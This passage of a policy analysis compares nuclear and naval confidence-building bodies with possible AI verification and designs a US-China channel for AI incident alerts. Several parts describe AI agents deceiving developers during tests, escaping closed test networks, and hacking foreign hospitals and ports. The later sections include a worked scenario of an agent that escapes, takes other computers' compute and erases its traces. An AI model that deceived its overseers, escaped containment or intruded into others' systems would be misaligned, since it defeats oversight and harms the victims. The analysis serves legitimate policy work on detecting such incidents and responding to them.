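The case for inspection is weaker for software than for hardware. The table shows roughly what inspectors could confirm with the developer's cooperation, and what secrets their access might expose.

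| Subject | What inspectors could confirm | What access might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Whether the declared chips are where the register puts them | A country's total computing power, including its reserves for military use |
| Data centres | Size, power use and ownership | Physical security, customers and weak points for sabotage |
| Large training runs | Whether computing use fits the declared work | The size and timing of the next model |
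| Algorithms | Very little without reading the code | The developer's most valuable ideas |
| Deployed models | How a particular version behaves in tests | Faults that an attacker could use and, with full access, the model itself |

An algorithm can be a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head. No satellite can detect it, and an inspector who saw it could memorise it. A limit on algorithmic research would therefore face a severe trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, and inspectors could never be sure that they had found all the research.

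Deployed models are easier to examine, but a test applies only to the version that inspectors see. A developer may update the model the following week or give it new tools, such as access to the internet. Military and intelligence agencies would resist showing a rival how they use a model. A developer can also run a model only inside the company, where its most important use may be helping to build the next generation of AI.

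Inspectors who check chips would also miss many of the failures that matter most for safety. Counting chip-days can't reveal that a model deceived its developer during a test, or that an agent got into a foreign government's website. To find such failures, inspectors would need to read the developer's logs and test records, much as the PCAOB's staff read audit files in Hong Kong. Those records could contain details of the model's abilities and training, so a government might let foreign inspectors count its chips but not read the records.

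Even monitoring equipment, if attached to thousands of a rival's best chips, could be used to spy on them or shut them down, so both sides would have to trust its design. Theft is already a worry without inspectors. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor might ease the trade-off by telling each side only whether the other had complied. Both governments would have to believe that the monitor's staff were honest and that no intelligence service had recruited them. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq makes that hard to believe. Argentina and Brazil built a joint agency for their nuclear inspections, but they had far less to hide from each other than the United States and China do in AI.

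Coe and Vaynman also expect it to be easier to monitor a country where companies own the relevant sites and a free press reports on them. American data centres fit this description better than Chinese ones, so China can already learn more from outside than the United States can. American negotiators would therefore probably want on-site inspections more than Chinese negotiators would, just as they wanted them more than Soviet negotiators did for much of the Cold War.

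The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's nuclear sites any time soon. It suggests that states might use satellites and other remote sensors to check agreed limits on missiles and bombers, and might cooperate to make this easier. For AI, similar monitoring could work for the construction of very large data centres, with chip sales as a second source of information. An agreement to limit these data centres would need no inspectors, but governments would have to restrict buildings that also serve ordinary businesses, and neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in doing so.

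Rivals might still accept a narrow inspection, such as counting chips at a few commercial data centres. This could expose few important secrets, as with the audit files that China opened to American inspectors.

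## Cases in which rivals worked through their own specialist agencies

Argentine and Brazilian engineers inspect each other's nuclear plants. American and Soviet admirals met every year during much of the Cold War to discuss near-collisions at sea. Power companies from both blocs reviewed the safety of one another's reactors. These arrangements fall between a network of supervisors and an international inspectorate, and they have lasted for decades. But either the rivals feared each other less than outsiders assumed, or their specialists avoided the most important secrets.

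### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in July 1991 to check that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each country supplies two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and six of the agency's twelve officers. Including 11 support staff, ABACC employs 23 people, fewer than the secretariat of the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

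ABACC can be so small because it borrows its inspectors. Each government nominates people who work in its own nuclear industry, and they join ABACC for particular missions to the other country. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), ABACC had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines on its list in 2024 and called on 55 of them. FATF also borrows experts for its visits, but they judge a country's controls, whereas ABACC's inspectors measure the nuclear material itself.

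ABACC's inspectors use much the same methods as the IAEA's inspectors. In 2024 they made 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and another 61 visits to confirm that plants matched their declared designs. Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up 71 per cent of the inspectors' working days, partly because a Brazilian power station was moving spent fuel and needed watching almost continuously for months. In 2025 ABACC made 119 inspections.

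An Argentine inspector has good reason to be thorough, because a Brazilian bomb would threaten Argentina first. Still, the two governments might agree to overlook each other's violations, and other countries would have no way of knowing. The IAEA therefore inspects alongside ABACC, under an agreement that took effect in March 1994.

ABACC collects the plants' accounts and sends them to the IAEA with its own inspection reports. The two agencies share cameras and draw samples from the same randomly chosen items. But the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) also requires the IAEA to make independent measurements.

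The agreement lets either country exempt nuclear material from the normal checks to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement that gives the IAEA no classified knowledge of the project. Brazil's navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s.

### The centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, raised the question of how much inspectors need to see. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with a share of 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. Brazil said its centrifuges had an unusual arrangement of magnetic bearings, which competitors might copy if foreign inspectors saw it.

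The 1991 agreement already let the IAEA read sensitive design documents on site without taking them away. The IAEA also wanted to see the centrifuges, but in April 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors out of much of the plant. When they returned that October, they could see pipes and valves but not the other components, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that the eventual compromise let Brazil screen the bearings in the first group of machines but required it to redesign the casings of later ones. In return, the IAEA's plan added surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges.

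Inspectors can learn a lot at those points. Suppose that 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, with 0.71 per cent uranium-235, go into a plant that makes 4 per cent fuel and leaves waste with 0.3 per cent. The plant should produce

1,000 × (0.71 − 0.3)/(4 − 0.3) ≈ 111 kilograms

of fuel and 889 kilograms of waste. If inspectors find much less, some uranium is missing, and samples of the fuel would reveal whether the plant had enriched it too far. They can check all this without knowing how the centrifuges work.

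This sum, like the IAEA's plutonium accounts, covers only declared material. Squassoni and Fite cite critics who point out that the IAEA does not verify how much each centrifuge can enrich, so an operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the surplus for undeclared fuel. Brazil's secrecy also encouraged rumours that it was hiding a design it had obtained covertly, perhaps from Germany or Pakistan. As with China's audit files, outsiders could not tell whether Brazil was protecting a real secret or hiding something embarrassing.

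### Whether ABACC reduced the rivalry

Argentina and Brazil took more than a decade to reach mutual inspections. The main steps appear in two Wilson Center document collections, *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* and *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, and in Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015).

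| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1977 | The two military governments call for nuclear cooperation, and an American congressman suggests mutual inspections |
| 1979–80 | They settle a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and Brazil's president visits Argentina, the first such visit in over four decades |
| November 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil that it can enrich uranium before telling the world |
| November 1985 | Argentina proposes mutual inspections, but Brazil agrees only to a working group |
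| July 1987 to November 1988 | The presidents visit each other's sensitive nuclear plants |
| September 1990 | Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, seals a shaft at a suspected nuclear test site |
| November 1990 | The two countries agree on common accounts and mutual inspections |
| July 1991 | They sign the treaty that creates ABACC |

Relations were not always friendly in this period. A month before the presidents met in 1985, a Brazilian air force plane flew twice over Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed the shafts at the Cachimbo test site, and the government denied their purpose until 1990.

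Some scholars see this as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, and the Wilson Center credits ABACC with resolving it. Spektor disagrees, drawing on declassified files and a three-day group interview with the negotiators. He found plenty of suspicion but little fear that the other country was about to get a bomb. Argentina knew about Cachimbo and decided not to let it spoil the talks. Both governments also wanted to protect themselves jointly against outside pressure, especially from the United States, to accept tighter nuclear controls.

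Spektor's account may understate the danger. Squassoni and Fite report that José Sarney, Brazil's president in the late 1980s, confirmed in 2005 that the military had earlier sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina. Officials who spent years building cooperation may also remember being less afraid than they were.

On either view, the rivalry had already eased a good deal before the inspections began. Brazil rejected mutual inspections in 1985 and accepted them only under a president willing to confront the armed forces. The informal contacts of the 1980s fit Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that governments use networks to get around outside constraints. The two governments turned to a treaty when they wanted the rest of the world to believe them.

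ABACC has still been useful since then, because some suspicion remained. In 2009 Argentine officials told American diplomats that if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to build a bomb, Argentina would respond by showing off advanced but peaceful technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Spektor also reports that some Argentines opposed a more intrusive agreement with the IAEA because it would make ABACC redundant and Argentina would lose its insight into Brazil's programme.

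### The American and Soviet navies

The Soviet Union greatly enlarged its navy after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and its ships began to meet American ones around the world. Crews harassed each other by sailing or flying too close and making mock attacks, and Soviet warships had serious collisions with American destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971. The United States had proposed talks in 1968. Once talks began, naval staff needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate an agreement, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed it at the Moscow summit in May 1972. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes that the first session took place in the same week that the two governments announced the summit, so the navies' practical talks also had political support.

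According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when they spy on each other. Captains use agreed signals to warn of actions such as launching aircraft, and each navy gives a few days' notice of dangerous exercises. After an incident, the navies exchange information through attachés, who are officers posted to the embassies. Delegations from both sides meet once a year to review the complaints.

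The agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving such rules out. Submarines did collide, but they depend on staying hidden, and the rules might have required both navies to reveal their submarines' positions.

The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first ten years. The agreement probably caused some of the decline, but the Vietnam War, which had brought the two fleets together, also ended in those years. Incidents continued, and a history reviewed in the Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 between 1972 and 2016, or about seven a year, that involved the American navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese one.

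Some breaches of the Incidents at Sea Agreement were deliberate. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around a ship that was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. They protested to the Soviet attaché, and after two more incidents the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). In 1983, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, Soviet ships tried to obstruct the American and Japanese recovery effort. The agreement could not prevent such behaviour, but it gave the navies a regular meeting where they could argue about it. The US Navy had missed only the 2020 meeting and was still holding the annual talks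 with Russia after the pandemic.

The admirals could be fairly candid because each side already knew most of the facts. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it and often photograph it. In the earlier reporting condition, B + qS > C, the chance of exposure, q, is therefore close to 1. If q is 0.95 and S is still 20, qS is 19, so a navy would report even if the harm from disclosure, C, were 10 and the benefit, B, were zero. In practice disclosure did much less harm, since the other side knew where the ship had been, and the benefit was large because a collision could have started a war.

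The model has worked less well with China. The United States and China signed a looser agreement on maritime consultations in 1998. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the two governments disagreed about who had caused it. China cancelled a round of the consultations in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against copying the 1972 agreement, partly because the Soviet Union shared America's interest in free movement at sea. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity well beyond its territorial waters, and naval officers can't settle whether a ship has a right to be there by agreeing on how far apart ships should stay.

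### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told the world nothing for more than two days, then made a short announcement on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That August, Soviet scientists gave the IAEA a surprisingly detailed account of the accident but mostly blamed the plant's staff. They played down a flaw in the control rods, which could briefly increase the reactor's power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983.

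Power companies from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Its members run almost all the world's commercial nuclear power stations, including those in the United States, Russia and China. WANO uses methods similar to those of a regulator peer network, but its members are operators rather than national agencies.

In a peer review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a team of experienced staff from other operators visits a nuclear power station for about two weeks. They watch people at work in the control room and the workshops, interview them, and compare what they see with agreed standards. Their report goes to the station's management, and WANO does not publish it. WANO members also send one another reports of equipment failures and near misses.

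The confidentiality of WANO's reviews makes managers more willing to show reviewers their weak points, but it also leaves foreign governments unable to tell whether anyone has fixed them. WANO can accept this because its task is to help operators improve, not to prove to a rival that they have kept a promise. Its reviewers also look only at commercial power stations, not weapons, and what they learn about maintenance or training would be of little use to an enemy.

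Nuclear plant operators seldom compete with foreign plants for customers, and an accident at one plant harms the others too. Italy, for example, closed all its reactors after Chernobyl.

It is hard to say how much WANO has improved nuclear safety, because better equipment and stricter regulators have also helped. WANO did miss some serious problems. Tokyo Electric Power, a member, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years. An engineer who had worked for a contractor had reported it in a letter to Japan's regulator in 2000. The regulator shielded the company by giving it the informant's name. After the 2011 disaster at the company's Fukushima plant, WANO's members agreed to reviews every four years instead of six.

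WANO's founders modelled it on an American body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a regulator. For years the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little result. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute renewed its criticism, and the leaders of the company that ran the plant left the following year. No worldwide regulator can shut down plants, so WANO depends on national ones.

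### Conditions for success and the nearest AI tasks

| | ABACC | Incidents at Sea Agreement | WANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Nuclear accounts and access to plants | Signals, notices and accounts of incidents | Safety practices and reports of faults |
| Who could see concealment | Inspectors from the other country and the IAEA | The other side's crew | Visiting reviewers, insiders and, after a large release, anyone who measures radiation |
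| What each side feared | Outside pressure and, less urgently, the neighbour's bomb | A collision that led to war | An accident that turned the public against nuclear power |
| Effect of disclosure on the balance of power | Small, with centrifuge parts screened | Small, with submarines left out | Very small, with weapons left out |
| Nearest AI task | Accounting for chips and their use | Alerts about AI systems that affect the other country | Confidential review of how developers test and contain models |

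An AI version of ABACC might send American and Chinese engineers to count each other's chips and check how much computing power the declared work had used. Developers could hide their code, as Brazil hid its bearings. But ABACC's inspectors come from the nuclear industry, and the equivalent people in AI work for competing developers, so they would be especially likely to take valuable ideas back to their employers. The accounts would also be less conclusive than nuclear ones, because the owner of a trained model can copy it without leaving a gap in any inventory. Most importantly, Argentina and Brazil set up their inspections when neither much feared the other and both had decided against nuclear weapons. The United States and China have made no comparable decision about AI.

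The naval model suits accidents that both sides can see. If an American drone controlled by AI nearly hit a Chinese ship, both navies would know, and a quick explanation would reveal little. An AI agent that spread into the other country's computers would be a harder case, since the victims might notice the damage without knowing who caused it. The model does not fit an accident inside a developer's own laboratory at all, because there are no foreign witnesses. Even accidents abroad can go unseen, as the Medicare breach did until OpenAI reported it. Any alert channel between Washington and Beijing would need to handle incidents that only one of them knows about.

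WANO's reviews are the best template for helping developers learn from one another's mistakes. But AI developers compete for the same customers around the world, and an honest account of how a model escaped may reveal what it can do. Reviewers would therefore have to limit themselves to subjects that reveal little about the model, such as how a developer cuts a test off from the internet and who has the authority to stop an agent. Better practice on those two points might have prevented or shortened the attack on Hugging Face.

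## Designing an AI network for rivals, tested on the US-China alert channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incident notification, which means alerting another state to a serious AI failure. They left almost every practical detail open, so the channel is a good test case for the choices that anyone designing a network for rivals would have to make.

### What the two governments agreed

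American and Chinese officials had met formally on AI once before, in May 2024. That meeting produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and two years passed without another. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

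At the time, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a modest protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Neither government wants these groups to have such models. Bessent also said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk.

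The Treasury leads the AI talks for the American side, alongside its trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for the economy, in New York and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He can offer each other tariff cuts in return for concessions on AI, which regulators could not do. But a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks, and neither man supervises an AI developer.

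The timing was awkward because on 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, a technique called distillation. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China called the charge groundless.

Both governments published short statements after Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text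 and "in November" in the Chinese one. The two accounts of the alert channel match better than the accounts of the 2022 audit protocol did, although they contained less to disagree about. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Neither statement defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

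### Shenzhen and the weeks after

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to tell each other how they test their strongest models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the plans listed neither subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public document specifying who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

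On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few. If so, chips are less useful in bargaining than the long queue of licence applications suggested.

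At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the alert channel nor any promise about military AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

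The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the commitment once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. The difference is large, because armed forces make thousands of small decisions a day, such as which drone to send where. Even the narrower promise would go further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which was about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. An outsider has no way to check such a promise, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

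As of 5 December, there seem to be no reports of the dialogue holding a separate session in November. The presidents may discuss the subject again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump said he expected to see Xi, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). They also have to decide what happens to their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thinks it is much easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI.

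### Which tasks to include

The narrowest option is a line used only for alerts. It would be quick to set up and give the two sides little to argue about. But officials who never meet between emergencies may disagree on what a message means. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders can endorse an idea and still get "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

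Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a broader arrangement, a standing body that would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the maritime consultations that the two militaries have held since 1998, and conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a use for them. China's cancellation of a round in 2022 suggests that these conditions may not be enough during a dispute over Taiwan.

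The US and China could also discuss what developers must do before they release a model. Gilad Abiri argues for this in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), because an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would be a start. The two sides could compare their methods for testing whether an agent can break out of a closed network, without revealing which models have done so. Agreeing on a common list of required tests would be harder while Trump rejects global rules.

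The network should combine alerts, definitions, test methods and joint reviews of known incidents, because each makes the others easier. It should exclude reports on secret capabilities and limits on training. Officials would have strong reasons to mislead each other about those, and the resulting quarrels could shut down the alert channel.

### What should trigger an alert

Bessent's phrase, incidents that could threaten national security, is too vague for an official who has to decide quickly whether to send an alert. At least four other triggers would be more precise.

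| Trigger | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or heavy financial loss | Easy to recognise | Often too late, and would have missed the Medicare breach |
| Any loss of control in a test | Gives warning before harm | OpenAI alone is said to have admitted more than 80 |
| A dangerous ability found in a test | Gives the earliest warning | Tells a rival what the model can do |
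| An AI system has probably reached computers in the other country | The other side needs the warning and can help | Misses failures inside the developer's own network |

The last of these is the best basis for a duty. It resembles the rule in the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, to which both countries belong. The convention requires a state to give warning when a radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another country, but lets it choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could likewise make alerts compulsory when effects cross a border and voluntary otherwise.

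A sensible rule would require an alert once the home agency thinks it more likely than not that the system has crossed the border. If officials had to wait for proof, a developer's lawyers could argue for weeks about whether they had it. If any suspicion were enough, the receiving side would get so many false alarms that it might stop reading them. The rule could also require an alert sooner if the event might look like an attack. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives particular weight to the danger that mistrustful governments could easily take an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

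### Who sends it, and how quickly

Presidents and ministers can speak with authority but are hard to reach, and a telephone line does not help if the person called needs permission to answer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

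Technical agencies would understand an incident better. CAISI is the American candidate, but it cannot compel developers to disclose anything. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which restricts chip exports to China, so Beijing may not welcome it as a partner. China's Cyberspace Administration can compel disclosure, but its officers would need higher-level approval before warning Americans of anything sensitive.

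The nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988 could be a model for a compromise. Duty officers staff them around the clock and exchange written messages in agreed formats. For AI, a small office on each side could have standing permission to send a first notice without asking a minister, and political leaders could then decide how much to add.

Developers could also send warnings themselves. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the plan is missing the private sector. A developer knows most about its own system and could tell the owner of a hacked computer directly, as OpenAI eventually told Australia. But governments would worry about companies passing secrets to a rival, and a company cannot reassure Beijing that an intrusion was not an American operation. A sound arrangement would have developers tell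 the victim and their home agency at the same time, and the agency would then tell the other government.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted about 60 hours, so an alert sent under New York's 72-hour rule could have arrived after the attack had ended. The sender should therefore give a first warning within a few hours, even if it can say little more than "this may be ours, and we are trying to stop it". Finding out what happened takes longer, so a fuller account could follow within three days and a report on causes within a month.

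The reporting deadline should run from when anyone at the developer first has good grounds for suspicion, which requires each country to put a matching duty on its companies. If it runs from when the home agency hears the news, a developer can withhold that news, as OpenAI did for 29 days with the Medicare breach, without anyone missing the deadline.

### What a sender may keep back, and how to check the rest

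Governments will not sign rules that require full disclosure, or will sign and ignore them. But if senders may withhold whatever they like, an alert can be true and still useless. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

To defend its computers, the receiving country needs the addresses the agent is working from, the accounts it has taken over, the approximate time of entry and any known way to stop it. The country may also want the model's name, code and training method, but it does not need them. The sender could keep those secret, provided that it marks each gap and gives the reason from an agreed list, such as "military" or "commercial". The receiving country will still not know whether the reason is genuine, but reviewers can later ask about a marked gap.

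The hardest item is a previously unknown software flaw that the agent used to get in. A description would let the recipient repair the flaw, or use it against others before they repair it. The sender could instead recommend a precaution, such as disconnecting a particular service, and describe the flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. A skilled recipient may work out the flaw from the precaution, so this only delays its discovery.

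An alert is easiest to check when it contains facts that the recipient can compare with its own records. The simplest check is to search the logs of the affected computers for the addresses listed in the alert. The sender can also supply a cryptographic fingerprint of its own logs, a short code that would change if anyone later altered them. If the two sides hold a review a month later, the recipient can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the logs since the alert, though not that the logs were complete to begin with.

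The contents of the message also help the recipient to judge whether the intrusion was an accident at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that before any message arrives Chinese officials see a 40 per cent chance that an intrusion from the United States is a deliberate attack. An honest American agency would send an alert after 90 per cent of accidents. But an attacker might send one too, as cover, say half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack once the alert has arrived is

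(0.4 × 0.5)/(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.27.

The alert has reduced suspicion without removing it. Now suppose that it includes a command that really stops the agent. The Americans might be able to provide this in 80 per cent of accidents, but an attacker would give away the means to end its own attack perhaps 5 per cent of the time. The chance of an attack falls to

(0.4 × 0.05)/(0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04.

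A message that would seriously harm an attacker's own interests if they sent it is far more useful than an apology, so the standard form should list requests for such messages first.

### What follows silence, and when to call inspectors

A quiet channel may mean that nothing has happened or that the home agency is withholding an alert. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an American AI agent gets into Chinese systems in any three-month period. If the American side would report 90 per cent of such cases, three months without an alert reduce the chance that one has occurred from 20 to about 2 per cent. If it would report only 30 per cent, the chance falls only to 15 per cent, and Chinese officials should keep looking almost as hard as before.

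The two sides could accept this. They could also require each agency to declare every three months that it knows of no unreported incident. An official hiding an incident would then have to sign a false statement. Some would refuse, although others would avoid learning of incidents in the first place. A third option is to give each side the right to ask the other about what it finds. If Chinese investigators found a strange program on a Chinese server, they could send a sample to their US counterparts, who would have 12 hours to answer "ours", "not ours" or "still checking". But asking would reveal what the asker has detected and what it has missed.

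Punishing silence automatically would be dangerous, because the origin of an intrusion is often uncertain and a criminal could route an attack through another country to provoke a quarrel. It would be safer to escalate an unanswered question from the duty officers to senior officials after a day, and to the two governments' political leads after three. Penalties, if any, should wait until there is good evidence of concealment, and should not apply to a country that owned up in time.

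Settling some disputes will require inspecting a developer's records. No inspectorate for AI exists, so the two countries would have to agree on a small joint or neutral team with limited rights, such as reading test logs on site without copying them. Agencies would send fewer alerts if every alert could lead to a visit, but if every visit required consent at the time, there would probably be none when it mattered. The best trigger for an inspection is therefore a contradiction, either between the sender's account and the victim's logs or between an agency's denial that it owns a program and later evidence tying that program to one of its developers. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting even these limited inspections. In the meantime, each side could at least use unresolved contradictions to judge how far to trust the channel.

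### An agent that escapes into both countries

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent's hacking skills one night on what it believes is a closed network. A configuration error leaves a route to the internet, and the agent takes it. The agent breaks into computers at a hospital group in Ohio and a port operator in Ningbo, and uses their spare computing power to continue its task.

| Time since escape | What happens under the design above |
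|---|---|
| 5 hours | The port operator notices strange logins and tells the Chinese authorities |
| 6 hours | The developer's monitors raise an alarm, and China's duty officer asks whether the program is American |
| 8 hours | The developer tells the home agency and both victims |
| 9 hours | The American duty officer sends a first alert with addresses, stolen accounts and a stop command |
| 11 hours | Chinese engineers match the addresses to the port's logs and stop the agent |
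| 3 days | The American side explains the configuration error and marks the model's name as withheld |
| 30 days | Officials from both countries review the case |

The four hours between the first discovery in Ningbo and the alert are the dangerous part. Chinese officials know that a program from the United States is inside a port, and they may suspect preparations for war if naval ships use that port. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An answer of "still checking" at the seventh hour would give Chinese commanders a reason to wait, though it would not settle the matter.

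Each side has good reason to use the channel in this version. The Americans expect China to trace the agent anyway and want help removing it, while China wants the stop command. China may still withhold some facts, because a full list of infected computers would show an adversary how the port's systems are connected.

If a Chinese developer had caused the accident, the home agency might hear of it sooner, because Chinese network operators have to report serious incidents within hours. But the warning to the Americans would be delayed, because a duty officer in Beijing who sent it without clearance would risk their career, and perhaps prison if the message described an unpublished flaw. The officer's standing permission to send a first notice would therefore have to override the 2021 rules on software flaws.

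### When only the home agency knows

In a variant of this case, the agent enters the port's computers, copies some files, deletes the traces and leaves without ever touching the hospital. Three weeks later, the developer finds the intrusion in its own logs and tells the home agency, but the port still hasn't noticed it.

Every safeguard that depends on the victim's knowledge is useless in this case. The rules require an alert, but nobody in China knows that the deadline for sending it is approaching. China has not found a strange program, so it sends no question. The Americans have given no account of the incident, and there are no logs in Ningbo that could contradict one.

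The home agency also has more to lose by reporting than in the first version. The agent got in through an unknown flaw that still works, and American intelligence officers may want to keep it. The agency reports if B + qS > C, where B is the benefit of warning, q is the chance of exposure, S is the loss from exposure and C is the loss from disclosure. If B = 2, q = 0.15, S = 20 and C = 14, the left-hand side is 2 + 3 = 5, which is less than 14, so the agency keeps quiet.

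A false quarterly declaration would make exposure more embarrassing, but even if it doubled S to 40, the left-hand side would be only 8. If the law instead required the developer to tell the port directly, q might rise to 0.7. With S back at 20, the left-hand side would then be 2 + 14 = 16, and the agency would do better to send the alert itself before Beijing heard from the port. The duty on developers therefore encourages honesty more than the declaration does, because it creates a second way for the news to reach Beijing.

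A government can close that path by classifying the episode and ordering the developer to say nothing. China's restrictions on sharing flaws already have much the same effect. An American case might still become public in other ways, but a Chinese one would probably stay hidden. To catch such incidents, a country has to rely on its own defences, which means keeping better logs at its ports and hospitals, storing them where an intruder cannot delete them, and regularly searching for programs that should not be there. A country can take these measures without anyone's agreement, and they make the rival's agency more honest by raising q.

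### Wider designs

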